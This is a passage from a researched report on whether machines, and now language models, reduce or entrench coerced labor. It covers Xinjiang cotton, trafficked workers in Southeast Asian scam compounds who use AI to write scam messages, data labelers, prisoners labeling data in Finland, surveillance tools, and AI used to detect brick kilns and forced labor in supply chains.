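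Chinese officials also cite the machines as proof that there is no forced labor, asking why a region that harvests most of its cotton mechanically would need to force anyone to pick it. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that people still pick most of Xinjiang's cotton under duress, but it would answer the wider charge of forced labor only if the state wanted nothing but cotton. In a 2023 comparison of the two systems, Zenz argued that Uzbekistan conscripted people mainly for economic reasons, while Xinjiang transfers them mainly for political ones. In his view, the Chinese government wants Uyghurs in supervised jobs because it believes this makes them easier to control and assimilate.

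An example with invented numbers shows why the government's motive matters. Suppose a coerced picker produces 10 more than he is paid, and recruiting and supervising him costs the state 8. A government that wants only the cotton gains 2. If a machine reduces the picker's surplus to 3, that government would lose 5 by coercing him, so it stops. A government that also values control over him at 6 gains 8 before the machine and still gains 1 afterward. If it can send him to a factory where he produces 7 more than his pay, it gains 5, so it will move him there. The employer in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model has no such political motive, which is one reason the model fits a planter better than this kind of state.

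The best evidence for a political motive comes from Chinese sources. A 2019 study by academics at Nankai University in Tianjin described labor transfers from the Uyghur area of Hotan as a way to reduce Uyghur population density and assimilate Uyghurs. The government later said that the study gave only its authors' personal views, but official documents also list changing villagers' thinking and strengthening ethnic unity as aims. Poverty relief may also have been a real aim, since southern Xinjiang is poor and officials had to meet income targets. Even if a program raises incomes, officials can still punish people who refuse to take part.

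There is less evidence about what happened to the pickers whom machines replaced, and no public study has followed individual pickers into their next jobs. The transfer program did not shrink as the need for pickers fell. The regional plan for 2021 to 2025 called for at least 2.75 million transfers a year, about as many as before, and officials reported around three million in 2023, when machines were picking most of the cotton. But these totals count transfers rather than people, include many jobs unrelated to cotton, and probably cover some villagers who would have gone anyway. Zenz and others also describe officials pressing Uyghur farmers to hand over their land to larger operators. Larger fields suit harvesting machines, and farmers who give up their land become surplus laborers whom officials can transfer.

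## Online scam compounds: trafficked workers and language models

In the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, criminal syndicates force people to sit at computers and write messages. Many of these workers befriend strangers online under a false identity, often posing as a romantic interest, so that the syndicate can later talk the targets into fake investments. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write the same messages, whereas the machines that replaced cotton pickers had to do physical work. The compounds are the first well-documented case in which AI can do the same work as coerced people.

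### Recruitment, debt and violence

*Inside the economics of Southeast Asia's scam centers* (Hansen, 2026) traces the boom in scam compounds to the COVID-19 pandemic, when syndicates in Cambodia took over closed casinos and empty apartment blocks. The business then spread to Myanmar and Laos. Some operations fit into a hotel or a few apartments, while others are the size of a small town. The compound at O'Smach, on Cambodia's border with Thailand, covered about 197 acres and had 10,000 workers (Wu, 2026, *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people*).

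Hansen interviewed an Indian man named Akshit, who spoke perfect English and had worked in banks and call centers. In 2024 he heard through a friend about a job in Cambodia that paid twice what he made in India, and he spent $500 to get there. His recruiter had sold him to a scam compound for $5,000. He worked 15 hours a day, seven days a week. Each member of his team had to bring in $10,000 a month to earn $800, but many fell short and got a few hundred dollars or nothing. When one man refused to work and asked the people he was supposed to scam for help, supervisors used electroshock batons on him.

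Compounds use debt as well as guards to keep workers from leaving. *The Business of Exploitation* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025) found that compounds charge workers for food, lodging and missed quotas. One worker worked 70 hours a week and spent his whole $600 monthly salary repaying his employer. Some contracts in Myanmar set a penalty of $1,500 to $22,000 for leaving. Families have paid ransoms of $3,000 to $100,000, and some never got their relative back.

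*UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia's multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (Mishra 2026) summarizes an investigation that the UN human rights office published in February 2026. All the victims the office interviewed had suffered or witnessed mistreatment amounting to torture. A Sri Lankan survivor spent hours immersed in a "water prison" after missing monthly targets, and a Thai victim had to bring in $9,500 a day or face fines, beatings or sale to another compound. People who reach UN interviewers have probably had worse experiences than the average scam worker, but their accounts come from many compounds and agree on how managers enforce quotas.

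Unlike Southern planters, who could rely on sheriffs and courts to hold their workers, scam syndicates have to hire their own guards, and they pay officials to stay away. One victim said his manager at O'Smach gave the local police $30,000 a month. Loughlin (2026) argues in *Digital Crime, Dirty Money and the State* that scam operations work through existing political authority rather than against it, contrary to the common belief that organized crime thrives where the state is weak.

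### How many people are held

The UN human rights office cites credible estimates that at least 300,000 people work in scam operations across Southeast Asia. That figure includes people who chose the work. Akshit guessed that 40 percent of the workers in his compound were there willingly and earned around $5,000 a month, although Hansen thinks he may have exaggerated. Some of those who came willingly may have been unable to leave.

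Nobody has counted workers in scam compounds well enough to establish a trend. In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be held and forced to scam, as reported in UNOG Newsroom's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia*. The office's later figure, at least 300,000, covers everyone working in scam operations across Southeast Asia, whether or not they are held. The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026) instead gives 300,000 as an upper limit for Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos.

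In July 2026 the IOM, the UN's migration agency, warned that its caseload was growing. Its director general, Amy Pope, said victims were coming from more than 80 countries and many had good English and university degrees, according to Associated Press' *Criminal gangs increasingly lure people to work in online scam centers* (2026). The IOM helped just over 3,500 victims between 2022 and 2025, a tiny fraction of the people thought to be in the compounds. The warning is good evidence that traffickers are still recruiting, but weaker evidence that they hold more people than before, because the caseload can also rise when raids release more people.

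### Who does the typing

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the work itself. It is based on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists.

Gressel and colleagues mapped one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, using floor plans sketched by victims and staffing figures confirmed by personnel managers. Of the staff, 87 percent, or about 260 people, made first contact with targets and built their trust, mostly by following scripts. The other 13 percent managed the business, ran the technology, laundered the money and took over from the chat workers when it was time to extract money from a target. Gressel and colleagues apply the 87 percent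 figure to scam labor generally, but data from one operation can't support that. Still, insiders from other compounds described the same division between low-level chat workers and senior staff.

From late 2024 the interviews also covered AI. All 34 people interviewed about it reported that they or their colleagues used it every day, mainly to translate, improve the wording of messages and draft replies. A person still ran each conversation. Some operations were testing ways for one worker to handle more chats at once, but nobody reported an operation that had automated the whole scam, or even all of the trust-building. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying for a model by the amount of text it processed.

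The 34 interviewees were not a random sample, since many came through charities and survivor networks. But all 34 agreed, and there is no obvious reason why finding interviewees this way would favor compounds that use AI.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could win people's trust. They told volunteers to expect a week of getting to know two people by text message, but one of the two was software built on two language models. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46 percent installed it for the AI partner and 18 percent for the human one. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI partner.

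In a group this small, the gap comes to about six people. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who lacked a real scammer's months of practice and were not threatened with beatings. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle for the human and a productivity tool for the AI, so some volunteers may have preferred one app. The volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, which a stranger has no reason to do, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The trial shows that a model could keep up a friendly relationship for a week without being caught, but it does not show that models are better at this than experienced scam workers. However, the software ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and much more capable models have since replaced them.

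### A worker with 50,000 targets

So far, AI has mostly let each worker do more. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (ABC News, 2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the television program *Frontline*, centers on Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a scam center in Myanmar. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month. He said he chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift, using software built on American AI models, while supervisors walked among the desks with electric batons.

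These are one man's records, and most of the 50,000 contacts must have been brief, because at 100 conversations a shift he could have talked properly to at most about 3,000 different people in a month. The wider investigation also drew on tens of thousands of leaked files and interviews with about three dozen current and former scammers from 19 countries, according to DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026), so his use of AI was not unusual, though the number of contacts may have been.

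A worker who can reach this many people is worth more to the syndicate. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, that gives the employer a reason to use more coercion, as the cotton gin did for slaveholders. Translation software may also make more people worth trafficking. In *Deceptive by Design*, written for the security nonprofit C4ADS, Di Girolamo (2026) points out that syndicates can now recruit workers whatever languages they speak. But the IOM still sees many educated English speakers among the victims, so traffickers evidently still value language skills.

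The same software also helps supervisors watch the workers. C4ADS examined a program called CloudSeven, part of a set of tools used by scammers in the Philippines. According to its maker, it logged employees' hours, took screenshots of their computers at random and gave managers AI-generated reports on their behavior. A separate translation tool stored each conversation and could translate it into Chinese. A Chinese-speaking overseer could therefore read what a worker had written in another language, and could presumably spot a plea for help like the one that got Akshit's neighbor tortured.

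C4ADS could not tell which AI models, if any, ran the part of CloudSeven that monitored screens. CloudSeven's makers sold it as ordinary office software and shut down in December 2025. The evidence shows that syndicates could buy such monitoring. The Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* also lists tracking employee performance among the uses of the software it found. Nobody has measured whether the monitoring led to more punishment or fewer guards. The batons in Koorimannil's account suggest that it had not replaced older methods.

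### The price of a worker and the price of a model

A rough way to check the insiders' claim that trafficked labor was cheaper is to calculate how low the price of using a model would have to fall to match the cost of a held worker. Amerhauser and Thill give most of the figures for the worker's cost. Compounds in Cambodia have sold workers to one another for $1,000 to $15,000. Those that pay a basic wage pay $300 to $700 a month. An armed group in Shwe Kokko, Myanmar, charged a tax of $248 per worker in 2024.

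The table spreads the purchase price and the tax over an assumed 12 months, since no source gives an average length of captivity. The middle column uses the $5,000 that Akshit's compound paid for him. The middle and high columns also divide the $30,000 police payment among 300 workers, the size of the operation that Gressel and colleagues mapped.

| Monthly cost of one held worker | Low | Middle | High |
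|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $83 | $417 | $1,250 |
| Pay | $0 | $500 | $700 |
| Tax and police payments | $21 | $121 | $121 |
| Total | $104 | $1,038 | $2,071 |

The totals leave out food, beds and guards, for which there are no reliable per-person figures. They also leave out the money a syndicate can recover by reselling a worker or ransoming him to his family. A syndicate can't collect a ransom for a language model, whereas a single large ransom for a worker could cover the cost of holding him for years.

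Companies usually charge for model use by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The break-even price per token is

P = C / (N × T),

where C is the monthly cost of the worker, N is the number of replies the worker handles in a month, and T is the number of tokens the model reads and writes for each reply. The sample conversations that Gressel and colleagues created for a separate test had 30 to 50 messages a day. Taking 40, with half from the scammer's side, gives 20 replies a day in each conversation. Gressel and colleagues write that workers manage dozens of conversations at once, while Koorimannil reported more than 100. Over 30 days, that makes 15,000 replies for a worker with 25 conversations and 60,000 for one with 100. A model has to reread its instructions and the recent messages every time it answers, so T is set here at 3,000, which is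 another assumption.

| Monthly cost of held worker | Break-even price per million tokens, 25 conversations | Break-even price per million tokens, 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $2.20 | $0.56 |
| $1,000 | $22 | $5.60 |
| $2,100 | $47 | $12 |

The model is cheaper if it costs less than the price shown. Those prices range from about 56 cents to $47, and doubling the number of tokens per reply would halve them all. The insiders could easily have been right that workers were cheaper in a compound that bought people cheaply, paid them nothing and made each of them run 100 chats. They are less likely to have been right about a compound that paid $15,000 for a worker who ran 25. If models do replace scam workers, they should therefore do so first where workers are expensive. Gressel and colleagues noted that model prices were falling, so the insiders' comparison from 2024 or 2025 may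 already be out of date.

But a syndicate can use both captive workers and models. A worker can probably keep up 100 conversations only because a model drafts and translates the messages, so cheaper models also reduce the cost of each conversation a captive handles. Replacing a captive is profitable only when he adds less revenue than it costs to hold him. A syndicate that relied entirely on outside models would also depend on companies that can cut off its access. OpenAI banned three accounts based on information from the Associated Press.

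Some of the work is still hard to automate. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that syndicates reserve the final stage, when a target hands over money, for their most skilled people, because a mistake there wastes weeks of preparation. Video calls are another such task. *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread* (Le, 2026) describes an advertisement from late October that offered $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a "model" in Pakistan. A security analyst who has read thousands of such advertisements recognized it as a job making video calls for romance scams.

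### Replacement or expansion

Gressel and colleagues expect syndicates to automate the whole process eventually, because models are getting cheaper and police pressure makes a building full of captives a liability. In *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia’s scam complexes* (Ang, 2025), Ling Li, one of the researchers, said that some centers already used AI to write and send the first messages, and that models might eventually take over the later steps too.

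Syndicates are still building compounds to house people. Satellite images show that at least 25 have appeared deep inside Myanmar since a crackdown along the Thai border in the fall of 2025. Devices at 13 or more of them had connected to the internet by the end of May 2026. *Amid Crackdown, Few Signs of a Slowdown in Scam Compounds* (Scherling, 2026) cites Australian reporting that newer compounds are farther from towns and look like ordinary apartments.

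Much of this construction may be relocation. Soldiers raided KK Park, one of Myanmar's best-known compounds, in October 2025, and a worker there said her company had already rented another building nearby. Frontline reported that raids earlier that year had freed more than 7,000 people without stopping the scams. New buildings therefore do not prove that there are more captives. No one has compared compounds that use AI with similar ones that do not, so AI's part in any expansion is unknown. High profits and corrupt officials could explain it without AI. But AI has not quickly replaced scam workers. They were using language models every day by 2025, and traffickers were still supplying new workers in the summer of 2026.

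Cambodia's government began a crackdown in July 2025 and announced in August 2026 that no scam compounds were left in the country, but Le found that many operations had moved abroad or split into smaller groups. In October 2026, police in the Vietnamese province of Thanh Hoa charged 88 foreigners who had allegedly been running romance scams from a rented hotel since June, with equipment brought from Cambodia. Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese investigator, estimates that setting up a 15-person operation there costs less than $4,000, which is less than Akshit's compound paid for him.

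Analysts who follow recruitment on Telegram told Le that voluntary applicants seem to be filling more of the jobs, and trafficking victims fewer. Experienced scammers now post résumés that list the languages they speak and the size of the teams they have managed. This could be the start of a real decline in coercion. The crackdown has made large compounds riskier to run, and a small team in a hotel has no wall or armed guards to hold people by force. If so, coercion would be declining because it has become harder and riskier, not because AI has become cheaper.

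Job advertisements are a poor way to measure consent, however. Akshit also went willingly, to what he thought was an ordinary job. Some of the new volunteers have little choice, even if no one threatens them. NPR's *Freed from Cambodia's scam compounds, trafficking victims face a new crisis* (2026) reports that the closures left thousands of foreign workers on the streets of Phnom Penh. Many had no money or papers, and scam bosses have tried to recruit them because they already know the work.

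### Why automation could weaken enforcement

Asian governments have often put pressure on Cambodia, Myanmar and Thailand after harm to one of their own citizens, such as the kidnapping of the Chinese actor Wang Xing in Thailand in January 2025. Li's main worry is that foreign governments and charities may lose interest in the compounds if language models replace the trafficked workers. The police would also lose informants, because much of what outsiders know about the scams comes from workers who got out.

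Hansen gives a reason to doubt this. He attributes the pressure on Cambodia to the many people in rich countries who have lost money, and automation would not reduce their number. The United States has set up a Scam Center Strike Force and sanctioned companies and people linked to the compounds, and Britain and the European Union have also acted. Governments whose citizens lose billions of dollars would probably keep pursuing the syndicates even if no captives were involved.

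But enforcement aimed at fraud does not necessarily protect the workers. Mark Taylor, a consultant who used to work for the US aid agency in Cambodia, told Le that the authorities there had closed buildings and arrested "slave laborers" while leaving most of the bosses alone. Some survivors also face prosecution for scams they were forced to run, which gives others a reason not to go to the police. If governments see scam centers only as a fraud problem, the remaining captives may find it harder to be treated as victims.

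Stephanie Baroud, an analyst at Interpol, doubts that AI will reduce trafficking at all. She expects criminal networks to use their existing trafficking routes for other purposes. Scam bosses already trade workers with one another, so they may release a captive replaced by a language model only if they can't sell him for other work.

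## AI's demand for human work and its use to control or protect workers

Language models can write the messages that scam workers type, but building the models takes human work. People label the data, mine the metals, assemble the servers and build the data centers. If employers coerce some of these people, AI could add to coerced labor even while it replaces captives elsewhere. AI can also make workers cheaper to hold captive, or easier for outsiders to find.

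### Data labeling

Many AI systems learn from examples that people have prepared by tagging images, sorting texts or rating a chatbot's answers. Technology companies usually buy this work from outsourcing firms or online platforms. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes most of these workers as underpaid independent providers who take small tasks from the platforms.

There is a lot of evidence of bad working conditions. *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), by the labor rights group Equidem, draws on interviews with 113 data labelers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, and describes psychological, sexual and economic harm. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites a survey of more than 700 platform workers by Oxford's Fairwork project, which rated none of 15 platforms above the "bare minimum" for pay, contracts and management.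 It also mentions workers who reported forced unpaid overtime and withheld pay.

Mpedi and Marwala (2025), in *Digital Shadows*, apply the term "forced labor" to data labelers, although they say the coercion is more often economic than physical. Economic pressure alone is not force, however. Withheld pay is a stronger sign of forced labor, because employers often use it to keep workers from leaving. But a company that simply fails to pay is cheating its workers, which is a different offense from forcing them to work.

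The formal complaints are mostly about pay and conditions. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) lists Equidem's allegations about a Scale AI subsidiary under headings such as excessive targets, irregular work and safety, not forced labor. It also records OpenAI's reply that the company had investigated the claims and found no evidence for them. In the United States, Scale AI has settled lawsuits alleging that it underpaid and misclassified workers, according to The National's *AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025). The Labor Department also investigated Scale AI but dropped the case.

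The clearest signs of coercion come from China. The news site Rest of World found in 2023 that labeling companies recruited vocational students as interns, often for less than the minimum wage. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Alleged exploitation of student interns in AI industry raises human rights concerns* notes that the students needed the internships to graduate, so those who quit may have faced a penalty, though not a physical one. Probe International's *China's AI boom depends on an army of exploited student interns* (2024) repeats a researcher's account of an intern who lived in a dormitory and could not go home for six months. That would be coercion by almost any definition, but it is one case, and schools have also sent students to factories on similar terms.

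The demand for data labeling comes almost entirely from AI, but many content moderators remove social media posts and would have that job without AI. Interview studies of both groups therefore can't attribute all the harm they find to AI.

### Prisoners in Finland

Metroc, a Finnish company that sells data on building projects, needed people who could read Finnish to train its software. In 2022 it turned to prisoners, because workers on international platforms rarely know the language and workers outside prison in Finland are expensive. The Criminal Sanctions Agency's *Development of artificial intelligence to be started in prisons* announced 12 workstations in four prisons, where prisoners would answer simple questions about construction texts.

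A prisoner interviewed in *Prisoners in Finland are being employed as data labellers* (Min, 2024) earned €3 a day at first and later €4.62. Sessions usually lasted three hours, so the later rate matches the €1.54 an hour reported in McMaster University's *Long hours and low wages*. The prison service replied that prisoners earn the same for other work and do not pay for food or housing.

Whether this is coerced labor is debatable. The Verge Today says of an earlier labeling scheme in Finland that prisoners there generally have to work or train. But the prisoner in Min's article chose labeling, partly for the money and out of curiosity about AI. The prison service selected this prisoner and translated the answers, so the interview is weak evidence of what other prisoners think. Consent matters here because the Forced Labour Convention exempts prison labor only if a public authority supervises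 it and does not place prisoners at the disposal of private companies.

Lehtiniemi, who studies the project at the University of Helsinki, argues in *What if it doesn't go wrong when prisoners train AI?* that strict prison rules keep out the worst kinds of data work. He also quotes a Human Rights Watch researcher who worries about the precedent because companies might send traumatic material to prisoners elsewhere. Oğuz Alyanak of Fairwork told Min that strict regulation can also keep problems out of public view.

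Metroc's prison data-labeling scheme is tiny. Finland has only about 3,000 people in closed prisons, and Metroc's own staff also label data. But the company turned to prisoners for a familiar reason, the price of labor. It could not move the work to a cheaper country, so it looked for people in Finland who would do it for much less than the going wage.

### Minerals, electronics and construction

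Evidence of forced labor is stronger in mining and electronics than in data labeling, but it is much harder to connect to AI. *How AI is being deployed to end forced labor in supply chains* (Runyon, 2026) reports that a list of goods at risk of forced labor has grown from 159 products in 2022 to 204, and names electronics among the five main types. The totals match a US Labor Department list that also includes goods made with child labor. The list may also have grown because investigators looked at more industries.

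Xinjiang Zhicun produced more than 60 percent of Xinjiang's lithium in 2024. The company and its subsidiaries recruited workers through the state's labor transfers, according to *Stories of Uyghur Forced Labour*, by the Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region. An older investigation by The Information and human rights groups linked seven Apple suppliers to alleged forced labor by Uyghurs and other minorities. Neither case shows that AI created the demand, since lithium goes mainly into batteries for cars and electronics, and the Apple suppliers were making parts for consumer devices.

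Construction raises the same problem. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Anticipating exploitation*, a British study from May 2026, cites a charity that heard of 492 potential victims linked to construction in 2024. The study predicts that fast building programs will increase the risk, but its main example is the government's plan to build 1.5 million homes, not data centers.

We cannot work out AI's responsibility for coerced labor just from the amount of a metal that goes into AI hardware. Suppose 40,000 people mine a metal, 10,000 of them under coercion, and AI hardware takes 3 percent of the output. AI's proportional share would be 300 coerced workers. But if supply is fixed and AI companies only outbid other buyers, AI adds no coerced workers. If new mines open to meet the demand and use only coerced labor, it adds about 1,200. The AI building boom has probably increased demand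 for some goods made with forced labor, but the evidence above does not support a numerical estimate.

### How monitoring makes coercion cheaper

An employer who holds workers by force has to watch them, understand what they say to one another, and find them if they run. Software can reduce the cost of all this. It can flag workers based on camera footage and activity logs, so that a supervisor checks only those workers. Translation software lets him control people whose language he does not speak, as overseers in scam compounds already can. Face recognition and digital identity checks make it harder for a runaway to travel, rent a room or find another job without being noticed.

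The table uses invented numbers. A supervisor costs $600 a month, and monitoring software costs $5 per worker. A worker who escapes gains $100, while one who is caught loses $150.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Workers per supervisor | 15 | 60 |
| Monthly cost of supervision per worker | $40 | $15 |
| Chance of being caught after leaving | 20% | 60% |
| Expected gain from trying to leave | $50 | −$50 |

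The employer spends less on supervisors, and the worker now expects to end up worse off by running away. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, coercion has become cheaper and trying to leave is worth less. The worker may then stay without anyone using violence, so outsiders would see fewer signs of force.

Employers already use such tools on workers who are legally free. Participants in consultations for *Engineered precarities* (2026), published by the German development agency GIZ, described live video checks on data workers and little tolerance for mistakes. Delivery platforms use software to assign jobs, set pay and impose penalties. These systems can make a job miserable, but whether a worker can leave depends on other things, such as debts and visas. Anti-Slavery International (2025) cites interviews with 43 migrant delivery workers in the United Arab Emirates that revealed signs of forced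 labor. Migrants there usually need an employer to sponsor their residence permit, which gives the employer power over them that an app alone would not.

States can combine monitoring with much stronger penalties. C4ADS (2026) found a 2024 government contract for a vocational school that a paramilitary organization runs in Xinjiang. The contract specified American processors, graphics cards and face recognition hardware to track students' movements, meals and curfew compliance in real time. The chips were too weak to fall under US export controls on AI chips. C4ADS also reports that people whom the region's surveillance system marks as high risk can face interrogation, detention or coercive labor, so officials can use the technology both to choose whom to coerce and to hold them. The Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation's *Forced Labor in Xinjiang* (2025) says another monitoring system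 effectively stops transferred workers from leaving their jobs.

The contract is good evidence of what officials wanted to buy, but it doesn't show how well the equipment worked or how many guards it replaced. To measure the effect on coercion, a researcher would need to compare similar workplaces before and after they installed such a system, and employers who use force have strong reasons to keep researchers out. The claim that AI lets fewer supervisors hold more people is therefore a reasonable prediction from known tools, but the size of the effect hasn't been measured.

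Data workers sometimes help build these tools without knowing it. GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* describes a 2024 investigation into gig workers in East Africa and South Asia who uploaded photos and drew boxes around people in security camera footage. Their work helped train face recognition systems used to suppress dissent in Russia.

### The British study of future risks

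The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner, a British official who monitors the country's response to modern slavery, asked a consultancy to identify threats up to 2036. The consultants reviewed research, official reports and news, then sent a questionnaire to experts from government, the police, charities and universities, and to people who had experienced exploitation. In a second round, participants saw the combined answers and could revise their own, a method known as a Delphi survey. The process produced a list of 21 threats, which was used in workshops to write five scenarios. More than 50 stakeholders took part, and representatives of 13 survivor panels reviewed the results.

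Participants rated the use of AI to recruit victims a "very high" impact threat, but delivery platforms and the gig economy only "moderate." They expected traffickers to use AI to produce convincing job advertisements, false identities and deepfakes, and to reach many more people at once. The study also lists data labeling as an emerging form of exploitation. It repeats the description of labeling centers, many of them in Kenya, as "modern-day slavery," but the only source it cites is a report of Kenyan workers' allegations against the company Appen.

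A Delphi survey shows what informed people agree on, which can be useful when a threat is too new for much data to exist. But the participants may agree because they have read the same news stories. According to the Commissioner's study, the threats reflect respondents' judgments and are not necessarily established fact. Its statements about AI in 2036 are forecasts, even where they extrapolate from what traffickers already do.

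The study also reports 23,411 referrals of potential victims to Britain's National Referral Mechanism in 2025, up 22 percent from the year before and the most since the system began in 2009. In her foreword, the Commissioner, Eleanor Lyons, says the increase is "not simply better detection" but a growing crime. She may be right, but referrals do not measure prevalence. They leave out victims whom police, officials and charities do not find or recognize, and they include people whose claims the government later rejects. The total also does not show how many cases involved AI.

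### Finding kilns from space

Investigators can use AI to look for forced labor too. Brick kilns in South Asia are an obvious target, because many of their workers are in debt bondage and the kilns are visible from above. Nazir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale*, collected more than 1.3 million satellite image tiles from around Lahore, Delhi, Kathmandu, Gazipur and Kabul. They scored several detection methods by

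F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of flagged sites that really are kilns and R is the share of kilns that the method finds. A perfect score is 1.

Their best model scored 0.79, barely ahead of a simpler one at 0.78. A method that looks for the red color of fired brick and then discards areas with many tall buildings scored between 0.17 in Kathmandu and 0.65 in Gazipur. The scores are not directly comparable, because the two leading models classified known locations using environmental data and the positions of their neighbors, while the color method had to find kilns in the images. In a test in Rajasthan, Foody and coauthors found every kiln with another AI method, but it also flagged many things that were not kilns.

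None of these methods can show whether a kiln's workers are free. If eight in ten flagged sites were kilns and three in ten kilns held bonded workers, an inspector who visited 100 flagged sites would find bonded workers at about 24. That could still be far better than searching without a map, but someone has to visit the sites and talk to the workers.

Nazir and colleagues also overstate the problem they want to solve. They mistake the global figure for modern slavery for the number of people in forced labor, and they place 29.3 million of those people in South Asia's brick-making belt, which is more than the estimated number in forced labor worldwide.

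### Tracing supply chains

Companies have usually looked for forced labor by sending auditors to their suppliers. But suppliers often know when the auditors are coming, and Runyon notes that one large auditing firm admitted in 2019 that its audits were not designed to detect forced labor. Manual surveys also reach fewer than a tenth of a company's indirect suppliers. AI tools can combine shipping records, company registers and news in many languages to show who probably supplies whom. US customs officers use one such tool, Altana Atlas, to enforce the ban on goods from Xinjiang. Another, Supply Trace, has cataloged nearly four million businesses.

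The accuracy of these tools is hard to judge. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amazon's sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, said of the company's tool that "nine out of 10 times, it's found the highest risk suppliers." Digital Watch's *Data against Modern Slavery* (2026), which reports the discussion, doesn't explain how that figure was calculated. The tool learns partly from audits. If Amazon also used audits to decide which suppliers were the riskiest, the tool could score well while missing the forced labor that auditors miss.

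A map of suppliers can also produce more warnings than anyone can use. The Freedom Fund's *Slavery Research Bulletin* (2026) summarizes a study, led by the University of Cambridge, that used machine learning to predict supply chains for cars, chocolate and fashion. More than 70 percent of components came through chains that included a firm linked to forced labor. This does not mean that forced workers made 70 percent of the components, and a buyer would still have to decide which suppliers to investigate.

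Few companies seem to use AI for this, although the evidence is thin. In a survey that Runyon describes, 13 of 73 organizations used AI in their supply chain operations. The researchers had contacted more than 7,500 organizations, so the few that answered may not be typical.

### From detection to release

Stopping a shipment does not by itself free the workers who made the goods. US customs has stopped nearly $4 billion in goods under the Xinjiang law, but Runyon does not say how much of this was due to AI or whether any workers benefited. Producers can also sell to other countries. The China Global South Project's *Uyghur Forced Labor May Be Distributed Across Global South Supply Chains* (2026) reports findings that enforcement is shifting the risk of forced labor rather than eliminating it.

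A project in Thailand tries to start with what victims report. The Global Data Partnership Against Forced Labor, whose partners include Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the IOM, is testing AI agents that compare records without sharing the underlying data. In the company's example, a survivor tells a frontline organization where she was held and who recruited her. An agent then alerts any company that uses the same site or recruiter, without revealing who she is. The company could act within days, and other workers at the site might benefit. But Mahendra Pandey, a former migrant worker on the January panel, warned that workers will not trust such a tool unless they help design it.

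The results published so far concern finding places and suppliers. Neither Nazir and colleagues nor Runyon reports that anyone was freed, and Digital Watch says the partnership has yet to work out how to measure a fall in forced labor. Better statistics would help. Re:Structure Lab's *The Economics of Forced Labour in Global Value Chains* points out that existing estimates lack detail on particular industries and firms, and proposes using AI to extract that detail from field studies.

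Those field studies still depend on asking workers. The Freedom Fund also describes a US Labor Department investigation of Indonesian migrants on distant-water fishing vessels, in which 77 percent of the fishers interviewed reported forced labor conditions. Investigators could have located the ships by satellite, but they needed the interviews to learn this.

Finding victims sooner will help only if someone acts on the information. According to the Commissioner's study, police in Britain seldom act on intelligence from the national modern slavery helpline, and the government is withdrawing dedicated funding for modern slavery policing.

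## What separates the cases in which coercion fell from those in which it grew

None of the machines discussed so far ended a system of coerced labor by itself. The table compares what each machine did, how output changed, what alternatives workers had, and who controlled the law.

| Case | Task mechanized | Did coerced people do it? | Output | Workers' outside options | Who controlled the law | Result |
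|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lords' water mills, medieval Europe | Grinding grain | Yes, for their own households | Unknown | Poor for most serfs | Lords | Serfs still owed labor |
| Industry in Prussia, 1821–1848 | Ironmaking and other factory work | Rarely | Grew | Poor, because of permits and fees | Reforming officials and nobles | Labor dues ended sooner where mills were common |
| Cotton gin, United States, 1793–1860 | Cleaning cotton | Yes, but most worked in the fields | Grew about fiftyfold after 1800 | Almost none | Slaveholders | Slavery expanded |
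| Steam sugar mills, Cuba, 1819–1886 | Crushing and boiling cane | Yes, but most worked in the fields | Grew several times over | Poor until the war of 1868 | Spain and the planters | Slavery lasted until Spain abolished it |
| Spinning machines, Britain, 1780–1847 | Spinning cotton | No | Grew enormously | Poor for pauper children | Landowners and employers | Mills used bound children, then free ones |
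| Cotton picker, American South, 1948–1967 | Picking cotton | Some did | Roughly flat | Better, thanks to city jobs | White voters and officials until 1965 | Planters stopped trying to hold workers |
| Cotton picker, Soviet Central Asia, 1958–1991 | Picking cotton | Yes | Grew, though officials inflated the figures | Poor | The state | Conscription continued |
| Cotton picker, Uzbekistan, 2017–2026 | Picking cotton | Yes, until conscription ended | Record harvest in 2026 | Better, thanks to work abroad | The state, under a boycott until 2022 | Conscription mostly ended before the machines came |
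| Cotton picker, Xinjiang, 2014–2023 | Picking cotton | Yes, alongside willing workers | Roughly steady in later years | Very poor for Uyghurs | The state | State labor transfers continued |
| Language models, scam compounds, since 2024 | Drafting and translating messages | Yes | Unknown, but each worker reaches more people | Very poor for captives | Governments, with some officials in the syndicates' pay | No clear fall in coercion |

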